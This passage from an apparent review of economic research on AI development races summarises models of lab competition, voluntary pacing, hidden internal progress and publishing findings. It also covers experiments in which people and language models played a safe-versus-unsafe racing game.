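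Consolidation may also happen for reasons unrelated to safety. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust like those of the railroad era. This would leave fewer firms, but they would not have to use the acquired resources for safety.

### When two rivals are the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, argued earlier that competition is most dangerous between two players and that players become less reckless as more join. In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe happens if anyone's technology crosses an unknown threshold. Only the least restricted technology affects the risk, so this is a form of leader-only risk.

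A player with tighter restrictions than the leader can loosen them to the leader's level without adding risk, so all players end up with the same restrictions, even if some want to win much more than others. The player that most wants to win determines how much caution is possible. Having no restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because a player that holds back alone doesn't make anyone safer.

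The number of players matters because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. Unlike in the earlier example, the cost of recklessness doesn't shrink to match. A player that crosses the threshold brings about a catastrophe whether or not it would have won. Comparing the gain with the cost, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(n − 1)π/(n(n + π)),

where π is the value of winning, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. If π is 0.1, going from two players to ten cuts the pressure by more than 60 percent. But if π is 10, going from two to four raises it by almost 30 percent. Two is the worst number only if π is at most 1. The result therefore applies to players who fear a catastrophe more than they want to win, and Polborn notes that it requires a fairly small prize.

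Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it first. Deploying early wins customers but also reveals whether the system is safe, and a rival that waits can learn from the result. If testing is unreliable and the two systems are very similar, both firms may wait for the other to go first, even when they would earn more in total by both deploying at once. If testing is reliable, similarity has the opposite effect, because a firm that finds its own system safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain by reaching customers first.

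### The prize and the hazard externality

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two reasons for labs to race. One is a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is the *hazard externality*, in which a lab's speed endangers every lab but the lab considers only the danger to itself.

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses another 5 percent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger from all later systems, so delay can make the takeoff safer. Without this accumulation, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not choose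 it and a common rule would not require it.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

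Suppose one of three labs considers arriving a month later. The delay lowers its expected payoff by 2.75 percent, with 0.25 percent from discounting and 2.5 percent from lower odds of winning the prize. But the lab controls only a third of the industry's hazard, so it will accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would reduce the hazard accumulated over the takeoff by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083.

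A rule that delays all three labs equally reduces the hazard at every lab without changing their odds of winning. Under such a rule, a hazard reduction of only 0.0025 is enough to justify another month of delay. The table also shows the results when only one of the two reasons for racing remains.

| What makes labs go faster than a common rule would | Hazard reduction that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
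|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and hazard externality | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every lab under a common rule also used 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall from 5.8 to 4.1 percent. Racing labs that did the same would still face a risk of 54 percent, partly because they would respond to the safer conditions by going faster.

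The effects of the prize and the externality multiply, so how much each contributes depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk if done first, but only 27 if done after removing the externality.

### How far to trust the calibration

The 18 months and 75 percent in the first row of the table come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The first row is therefore not a prediction, and the model contributes only the comparison with the other rows.

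The 69-month takeoff also depends heavily on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By the end of this slow takeoff, each lab has about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, so even 0.06 percent of it is more than the lab's entire initial stock. If investors stopped paying for new data centres because capability research had almost ceased, the takeoff would last much longer. A less drastic shared rule, which delays arrival by at most 12 months, still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

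A common rule achieves less when the initial risk is lower. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the best common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent and stretches the takeoff to about 48 months. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest for the prize then accounts for 44 percent of the extra risk, compared with 65 percent in the main case.

If the racing risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to explain why labs spend half their computing power on research, even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though these are for AI in general, not for a full-speed takeoff. If developers believe the risk is that low, a policy that only shrinks the prize would probably do little to slow them.

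### Whether each new lab brings its own danger

In the main version of the model, each lab accounts for an equal share of a fixed total hazard. A fourth lab therefore adds no hazard directly, but it makes every lab race harder. Each lab now accounts for a quarter of the hazard instead of a third, and has another rival to take the prize from. In the other version, each new lab adds as much hazard as each existing one.

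The table gives the hazard reduction that would persuade a racing lab to delay another month, so a higher number means the lab is more determined to race. Gan reports the risks for the fixed total, but the risks in the last column are estimates interpolated from the paper's other results.

| Labs | Required reduction, fixed total | Risk, fixed total | Required reduction, own hazard | Risk, own hazard |
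|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 53% | 0.075 | about 55% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 75% | 0.083 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 81% | 0.080 | about 83% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 81% | 0.075 | about 87% |

With a fixed total, the risk stops rising at four labs because they already use the maximum 95 percent of their computing power for research. When each lab brings its own hazard, five labs race no harder than two because each expects a smaller share of the prize, while the danger from its own research stays the same. The total risk still rises as labs are added because more of them can fail.

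The two versions suggest different policies. If total hazard is fixed, the number of labs doesn't affect risk at any given common speed, so a regulator could let new labs in and control everyone's speed. If each lab is a separate source of accidents, new labs add risk even under a speed limit.

### One lab slows down alone

If one of three labs cuts its research to the common rule's level of 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is only 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained lab, which now poses little danger. Even if its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent.

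When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. That favours caution, but extra speed may also become more rewarding. In Gan's model with n labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times the business a lab keeps without winning it. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much with three labs, 8 times with four and 80 times with ten. A slight slowdown by one lab is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are many labs.

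This effect works through the prize. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture a different effect, in which rivals race for longer because a dangerous competitor has stopped. In Gan's model, danger from one lab reduces a second lab's expected payoff by the same proportion however fast the second lab goes, so removing that danger makes the second lab better off but gives it no reason to go faster.

### Publishing every finding

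Under ideal conditions in Gan's model, sharing capability research slows labs to the pace of the common rule. Every lab publishes each finding at once, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which ends the contest for the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so if one lab slows down, the whole industry arrives later and the hazard falls everywhere. The lab therefore weighs what it loses from delay against the full reduction in hazard. Labs spend 0.06 percent on research with a shared frontier, compared with 0.33 percent if the contest were removed but their frontiers stayed separate.

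In growth models by Aghion and colleagues, limited imitation speeds up innovation because it helps firms catch up with their rivals, and firms that are level can still gain by pulling ahead. Partial sharing of AI research could likewise bring developers level while still rewarding whichever one pulls ahead next.

In practice, open releases are only partial. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which improves its odds against each rival by about 25 percent in the calibration. Labs can also keep their best research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read what the labs publish without publishing anything themselves.

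Sharing also changes the capability profile. If developers A to D from the earlier examples published everything, all of them would reach A's level of 1.0. The sum of their levels would rise from 2.85 to 4.0, and D, by far the least careful, would have frontier technology. This danger doesn't appear in Gan's result, which assumes that the hazard comes from AI escaping its developers' control and that all labs are equally careful. If the main worry is misuse or a reckless developer, sharing could make the world less safe even if it slowed progress at the frontier.

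### When the labs are not alike

Both 2026 models describe an industry mainly by its number of firms and treat those firms as similar. In Gan's model, all labs start at the same level with the same computing power, and each chooses a single research share for the whole takeoff, so none can react to a rival's lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results concern the number of firms and each firm's resources. Neither model can distinguish an industry of four equally capable developers from one with a leader and three developers behind it.

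The resource example suggests that the division of resources between firms affects risk. With two equal firms, the disaster risk was 22 percent. If one firm has 80 percent of the same total resources, it spends 18 percent of its share on speed, the smaller firm spends 25 percent of its share, and the overall risk is 20 percent. This is closer to the single-firm figure of 14 percent, even though there are still two firms. The weaker firm is also more reckless, as in the models of Armstrong and colleagues where teams know only their own capability.

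Gan's formulas also suggest that the prize gives labs slightly less reason to hurry when one has a clear lead. When three labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent by improving its odds of winning the prize. If one lab is a year ahead, the increase is about 2.1 percent for the leader and 2.3 percent for each of the others. These figures assume the gap stays fixed, but a leader that can see its rivals may choose to slow down and let the gap shrink.

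## When a leader pauses for its rival to catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, unlike in Gan's model, a leader can slow down when it sees that its rival is behind. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei called for slowing AI down until safety research could catch up. They ask whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

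Pauses are reversible in this model, unlike the permanent stops in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that slows down can't prove that it will stay slow, but it can race again if its rival takes advantage.

### Distance above safety and the gap

At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

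The firms' choices depend on D, the leader's capability minus the safety threshold, and G, the gap between the leader and the follower. If the leader advances at speed a while the follower races at speed 1, D changes at the rate a − g, where g is the rate at which the safety threshold rises, and G changes at the rate a − 1. A leader that races therefore keeps its lead but moves further above the safety threshold. If it pauses, both D and G shrink.

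The frontier poses no danger while it is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold it is hazardous, and the hazard may grow the further the frontier is above it. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard, which lasts until safety catches up. The follower adds nothing to the hazard, so this is again leader-only risk.

A firm's profit is again e^(αx − βy), where x is its own level and y is its rival's. In the main example, α = 2, β = 1, the discount rate r is 3 and g = 0.5. The hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the safety threshold. If both firms race from that threshold, the chance of disaster reaches 80 percent after one unit of time.

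The unit of time is arbitrary. If it were 30 years, the discount rate would be 10 percent a year. But the model also requires r to exceed α − β, so the profits of two racing firms can't grow faster than the firms discount them. That requirement may not fit an industry growing as fast as AI.

### The pacing strategy

Fudenberg and Koh construct a strategy that tells each firm what to do in every situation.

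- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead makes its best response to a racing follower. This may be to wait at once, to race for a while and then wait, or to race forever. Waiting means pausing while above safety and advancing at speed g once on the threshold.
- Level firms race if they are below safety, advance at speed g if they are on the threshold, and pause if they are moderately above it. If they are far above it, they race.

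Suppose the leader is at 0.20, exactly on the safety threshold, and the follower is at 0.10. The leader slows to a speed of 0.5 and the follower races at 1, so they meet at 0.30 after 0.2 units of time. Both then advance safely, and there is never any danger.

If the leader instead starts 0.1 above safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival, it pauses. The follower catches up after 0.1 units of time, when safety is still 0.05 behind. Both firms pause for another 0.1 units and then advance at the same rate as safety. The chance of disaster during the whole wait is about 6 percent.

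In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm slows down when its rival does. Here, the follower keeps racing because its progress raises its profits and adds no danger while it is behind. Catching up quickly also shortens the leader's wait, and the leader would have less reason to wait for a slower follower.

The leader could close the gap immediately by giving its rival the missing technology, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's pact shares its discoveries. In the first example, sharing would be worth 0.362 to the leader, in multiples of its initial profit per unit of time, compared with 0.345 for racing. Letting the rival catch up on its own would be worth more, 0.370, because the leader would keep some of its advantage for longer. The leader has no safety reason to hurry, since it is already on the threshold.

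### How large a lead the leader will give up

A leader that waits on the safety threshold loses its lead, so the value of waiting depends on what happens after the rival draws level. In the example, the leader's profit stays constant during the wait, because its own progress raises it exactly as fast as the rival's progress lowers it. Waiting is worth

1/3 + (v − 1/3) × e^(−6G),

where v is the value of the game once the firms are level. It is 0.4 if both then advance with safety and 0.345 if both race.

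With a lead of 0.1, waiting is therefore worth 0.370 if the rival then joins in. If the rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until it is caught and 0.3448 by racing immediately. This small difference is enough to make the leader race, because slowing down would give it a short period of safety but lose its lead for good.

A leader that is unsure what its rival will do can weigh these outcomes by their probabilities. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to slow down after catching up.

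| Lead | Time until caught | Value if the rival then paces | Value if the rival then races | Required chance that the rival paces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.348 | 0.336 | 73% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.335 | never enough |

A leader more than about 0.29 ahead races even if it is certain that its rival would cooperate. So a close runner-up makes the leader more willing to be careful, the reverse of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader that lets a rival pass loses the only prize. In this model, both firms keep earning profits, and a leader with a narrow lead loses little by letting its rival draw level.

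### Racing first, or never waiting

A leader whose capability is already above the level of safety may race a little further before it pauses. Racing preserves its lead and, if the hazard rises gradually, adds little danger at first. Fudenberg and Koh show this in an example where safety advances at a rate of 0.9, so a racing leader pulls away from it at a rate of only 0.1. The leader races and then pauses, and the follower catches up with it before safety does.

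A leader will race ahead and then pause only if the hazard grows as its capability rises further above the safe level. If the hazard is the same everywhere above that level, going further never makes waiting more attractive, so the leader either waits immediately or races forever.

The other reason never to wait is that safety may be too far behind. For level firms, the formulas give these values with the main example's numbers:

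| Distance above safety | Wait until safety catches up | Chance of disaster during the wait | Value of waiting | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 6% | 0.350 | 0.291 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 44% | 0.247 | 0.220 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 93% | 0.151 | 0.151 |

Beyond 0.65, the firms would probably not survive the wait, so they prefer to race and collect what profits they can. Because the strategy calls for racing in the most dangerous situations, voluntary pacing has to begin before the frontier is too far ahead of safety.

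### The three regions

The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9.

Whether firms pace or race depends on how the effective hazard compares with the profit growth they give up by slowing from full speed to g. If both slow down, each firm's profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. If one firm slows down alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, or 1. It loses more because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two numbers are the cutoffs in the main theorem:

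- **Below 0.5**, racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- **From 0.5 to 1**, racing and the pacing strategy are both equilibria.
- **Above 1**, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not.

The theorem concerns strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the current safety threshold, not on how the firms got there.

Low risk rules out pacing because either firm can do better by racing. If the effective hazard is 0.3, pacing together is worth 0.4, while a firm that races from the threshold gets 0.435 if its rival also races and at least that much otherwise. The risk is low only compared with the profits from racing. At a constant hazard of 0.3, two firms that raced forever would still eventually meet with disaster.

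At 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but they may end up racing. If either the leader or the follower always races, the other does best to race too. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

When the effective hazard is above 1, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. At an effective hazard of 1.2, for example, racing is worth 0.313, while a leader with a very large lead could get 0.333 by advancing with safety forever. More danger therefore makes firms more cautious, whereas in Tan's model a more damaging catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy despite expected losses. The results differ because a leader here can reduce the danger by slowing down.

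Faster safety progress also favours pacing, although it makes racing less dangerous. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.45. But the cutoffs also fall, to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms now give up less by moving only as fast as safety progress allows. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

Progress in safety research can't always achieve this. If the hazard were less than 4 times the distance above safety, instead of 6.4 times, racing would remain an equilibrium no matter how close g came to 1. A race would then move the frontier away from safety so slowly that firms would have little to fear from it.

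Patience helps too. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, because more patient firms care more about the high hazards late in a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, patience did not affect when a lone firm stopped.

### The threat of racing again

The pacing strategy is forgiving. If one firm gets ahead, it only has to wait for its rival to catch up, and then both advance with safety again. Firms that remember the past can use a harsher rule: advance with safety as long as both have always done so, and race forever once either has not.

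Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing for both firms, at every capability level they will pass through. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, but only if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Within that limit, the threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race. In the example, where pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 0.345, a firm that breaks the arrangement loses about 14 percent of the value of its future profits.

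If pacing is worth less to a firm than racing, the threat of racing doesn't deter it, because it would prefer to race anyway. Firms might still find some other way to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh can rule this out only if firms discount the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5. A discount rate of 3 and a hazard below 0.5 add up to less than 3.5, so cooperation can't be ruled out in that case.

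Some forms of cooperation are also less safe than pacing. If the hazard above the safety threshold is constant and in the middle range, patient firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other pauses. The discount rate and the hazard must add up to less than α. In the example, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would meet this condition. Because the firms cooperate for profit, they would then prefer taking turns, which takes the frontier above the safety threshold.

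There is a limit to how dangerous the race can become, however. Suppose two firms are level on the threshold and one pauses. The other then controls the frontier, and since a disaster would end its profits, it has reason to let safety catch up. The firm that paused can therefore count on a minimum payoff. A path can't be an equilibrium if its accumulated danger would push the firms' average payoff below that minimum. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that r exceeds α and safety advances at more than half of full speed.

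### Hidden internal models

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a new model becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag L. Profits and danger also begin at deployment.

A firm can now race in secret for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it can keep even if its rival responds by racing. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when detection takes longer.

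How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the example's other values and a constant hazard above safety, the limits are:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Secret lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

When the hazard is only slightly above the lower cutoff, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a small secret lead is tempting. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would rather advance with safety even if its rival would never find out about cheating. But racing by both firms is still an equilibrium at any lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

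Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outsiders such as the evaluation group METR follow their internal progress. A shorter lag never makes pacing harder here. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could undermine a joint stop between firms that doubted each other's rationality, but the firms in this model have no such doubts.

The assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is questionable, since a model can be stolen or cause an accident while still inside the company that built it. If the danger began before deployment, a firm that cheated would face it before earning anything from its new model, so cheating would be less attractive. But a rival that kept to the agreed pace could be in danger without knowing it.

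### A third firm close behind

Fudenberg and Koh solve this game only for two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, they extend some results to any number of firms, but only for permanent stops. It is an open question how a third firm would change the game when pauses are reversible. The following illustrations don't come from either paper.

Suppose developers A, B and C have capability levels of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75, A is at the safety threshold, and the other numbers are those from the main example. If B were A's only rival, A would wait as long as it saw at least a 48 percent chance that B would slow down after catching up.

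Now suppose C joins A and B, and each rival's progress hurts A half as much as B's did alone. A waits for both, but all three race if either rival refuses to slow down. Waiting is then worth 0.351 to A if both cooperate and 0.338 otherwise, compared with 0.345 for racing. Waiting is therefore better for A only if the chance that both cooperate is above 53 percent. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to cooperate, each must be about 73 percent likely to do so. Adding C hardly changes what A gains from successful pacing, but A now needs two rivals to cooperate instead of one.

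A third firm also complicates the threat of renewed racing. If only C breaks the pace, A and B could either race in response or keep to the pace and let C pull ahead. Unlike in the two-firm case, racing to punish C would also end the cooperation between A and B, even though neither of them broke it.

The outcome also depends on whether runners-up are dangerous. If the total hazard is constant when all firms are above safety, and each firm contributes an equal share, a firm that slows down alone removes only its own share. With three firms, racing then remains an equilibrium until the total hazard reaches 3, instead of 1 when only the leader poses a risk. Pacing by all three is still possible from 0.5 upwards, because together they can remove the whole hazard. So the range in which firms could pace but may race instead becomes much wider.

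If each firm instead adds its own hazard of 0.3, the total is 0.6 for two firms and 0.9 for three. Both totals are above the lower cutoff of 0.5, while the leader's hazard alone is below it. Dangerous runners-up would then make pacing possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, much as they made a joint stop more valuable in the model with permanent stops.

Letting a rival catch up may be unsafe in this case. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.1 above the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its follower, so the follower is exactly at the threshold. Under leader-only risk, the follower can race up to the leader's level without adding any danger. If the follower is dangerous in its own right, it should advance only as fast as the threshold rises. It would then catch up after 0.2 units of time instead of 0.1, when the threshold reaches the leader's level. The delay is short, but the follower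 would have to give up profits while its rival was still ahead, and a third firm just behind it might not do the same.

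## Experiments with people and language models in races

Theoretical models can show what a developer should do when it falls behind, but not what people actually do. Two experiments published in 2026 used the same simple game to study this. In the first, from July, pairs of people played online for money. In the second, from August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models played with how those people had played.

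### The game

Each player runs a company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between a safe step, which adds 1.0 to their progress, and an unsafe step, which adds 1.5. Each player also earns 1 token if both take the safe step, or 2 tokens if both take the unsafe step. If only one player takes the unsafe step, that player earns 2.4 tokens and the other earns 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The company with more progress then wins 100 tokens, or the two split the prize if they are tied.

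Only the winner, or tied winners, can suffer a setback, and only at the end of the race. A winner's risk of a setback is the share of its steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A setback wipes out everything the winner earned in the race, while the loser keeps its tokens however many unsafe steps it took.

Here is one possible race with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

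| Round | A's step | B's step | A's progress | B's progress | A's tokens | B's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 |

B wins and has 109.4 tokens at stake. Three of its six steps were unsafe, so its setback risk is 30 percent and its expected payoff is about 77 tokens. A keeps its 7.6 tokens for certain.

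If A had taken an unsafe step in round 6, it would have drawn level, with a 30 percent risk of losing 59 tokens and an expected payoff of 41. A follower in this game has almost nothing to lose by gambling to catch up. For B, another unsafe step in round 6 would have lowered its expected payoff from 77 to 66 if A stayed safe, but raised it from 41 to 66 if A tried to catch up. The leader's best choice therefore depends on whether it expects the follower to try to catch up.

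### Where the game comes from

The game derives from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a population of developers who race against each other and tend to copy whoever earns more. In one scenario, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and a large prize is within reach. If the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent, everyone is better off when all develop safely, but safe behaviour prevails only above 78 percent. Between these thresholds, imitation leads the population to develop unsafely, which leaves everyone worse off. In races between five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins the race.

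A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), placed the developers in networks. Unsafe behaviour became much rarer when a few developers had far more connections than the rest.

### What people did

The July experiment recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the 100-token prize was worth £2. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. On average, they chose the unsafe step 58 percent of the time.

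The researchers concluded that falling behind makes people less safe. Their estimates support this only in part, because the effect of position depended on what had happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe step, for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

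The first figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to +80 percent. At that figure, a player who chooses the unsafe step half the time when level would choose it 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead. The other three figures come from adding up the published coefficients, which doesn't give their uncertainty. Pham and colleagues reran the analysis on the public data and got nearly identical coefficients.

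A simpler analysis in the July paper, which assumes that position has the same effect after every kind of round, found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Players who were ahead were a little more likely to take an unsafe step, though the difference could easily be chance. This doesn't prove that leading makes people reckless, because unsafe steps put a player ahead, so the leaders include more people who were reckless from the start. That could hide a real tendency for leading to make people more cautious. Only an experiment that assigned head starts at random could separate the effect of leading from the recklessness players began with.

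The rival's last move mattered more than position in the race. A player who would choose the unsafe step half the time after a safe move by the rival would choose it an estimated 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one, with an interval from 65 to 75 percent. Some of this increase may reflect differences between pairs rather than retaliation. When a player's own last step was safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 90 percent in one analysis, but by only about 33 percent in another that allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout.

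The size of the risk had surprisingly little effect. People chose the unsafe step 56 percent of the time at maximum risks of both 60 and 90 percent, the two levels the researchers had planned to compare. The researchers then added a 10 percent condition, in which people chose it 64 percent of the time. That difference is barely significant in a simple statistical test, and not significant in a more careful one that accounts for the pairing of players and their backgrounds. It is also hard to interpret because the researchers recruited this group later and 69 percent of it came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups.

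An evolutionary model of the same game predicts that unsafe play falls from 99 percent at the lowest risk to 2 percent at the highest. At the highest risk, two players who always took unsafe steps could expect about 7 tokens each, compared with 59 each for two who always played safe.

Participants' attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices in the race either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 tokens to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015).

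### What language models did

Pham and colleagues compared the people with seven models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each chose the unsafe step in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
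| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Opus 5 almost always took unsafe steps at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest. The three Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose, but GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to it. If a simulation used copies of one model to represent several companies, those companies could therefore behave far more alike than a group of people would.

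Language models differed in how much their position in the race mattered to their choices. In a statistical model of each player's choices, the gap between the companies accounted for 44 percent of the predictive weight for GPT-5-nano, 14 percent for people and 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The rival's last move accounted for about half of the weight for both people and Sonnet 5.

Instructions could outweigh all of this. In five of the seven models, a sentence describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models' choices may therefore reflect the prompt more than how a developer would respond to a rival.

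It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those about the current state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. The larger models may well do better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they understand the race.

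### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models from the table. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe step 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

These races can't isolate the effect of extra competitors, because adding them also changed the payoffs. In each round, the companies share 4 tokens in proportion to their speed, and each safe company pays 1 token. If all the companies are safe, each earns 1 token in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five. A company in a larger group therefore has a reason to abandon safety even if it ignores its rivals' progress.

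GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 20 percent of the time when it was first or tied for first, and 33 percent when it was last. But when the prompt called for high risk-taking, it took them 63 percent of the time when first or tied for first, and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because taking unsafe steps put the model in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

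Better evidence on larger contests comes from weightlifting, where athletes announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight is a bigger gamble. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes in major championships. Athletes took the largest risks in about sixth place, where they attempted 1.8 kilograms more than when they were leading, a difference equal to half the usual increase between attempts. Further down they became more cautious, and below 17th place they took about as much risk as leaders. If AI developers behave similarly, those within reach of the leader would gamble most, and those far behind would have less reason to.

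In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), adding players to a conflict game raised the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 81 percent. War differs from unsafe development, but the result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the flat figures for the two GPT models.

### What this says about real developers

The July experiment offers modest support for the idea that a developer cuts corners when it falls behind, and somewhat stronger support for the idea that it copies a reckless rival. Neither result gives a usable estimate for a real company. The players were individuals competing for £2, they saw their rival's exact progress, and most races were over in about ten rounds. A company has far more to lose and has to answer to a board, safety staff and regulators.

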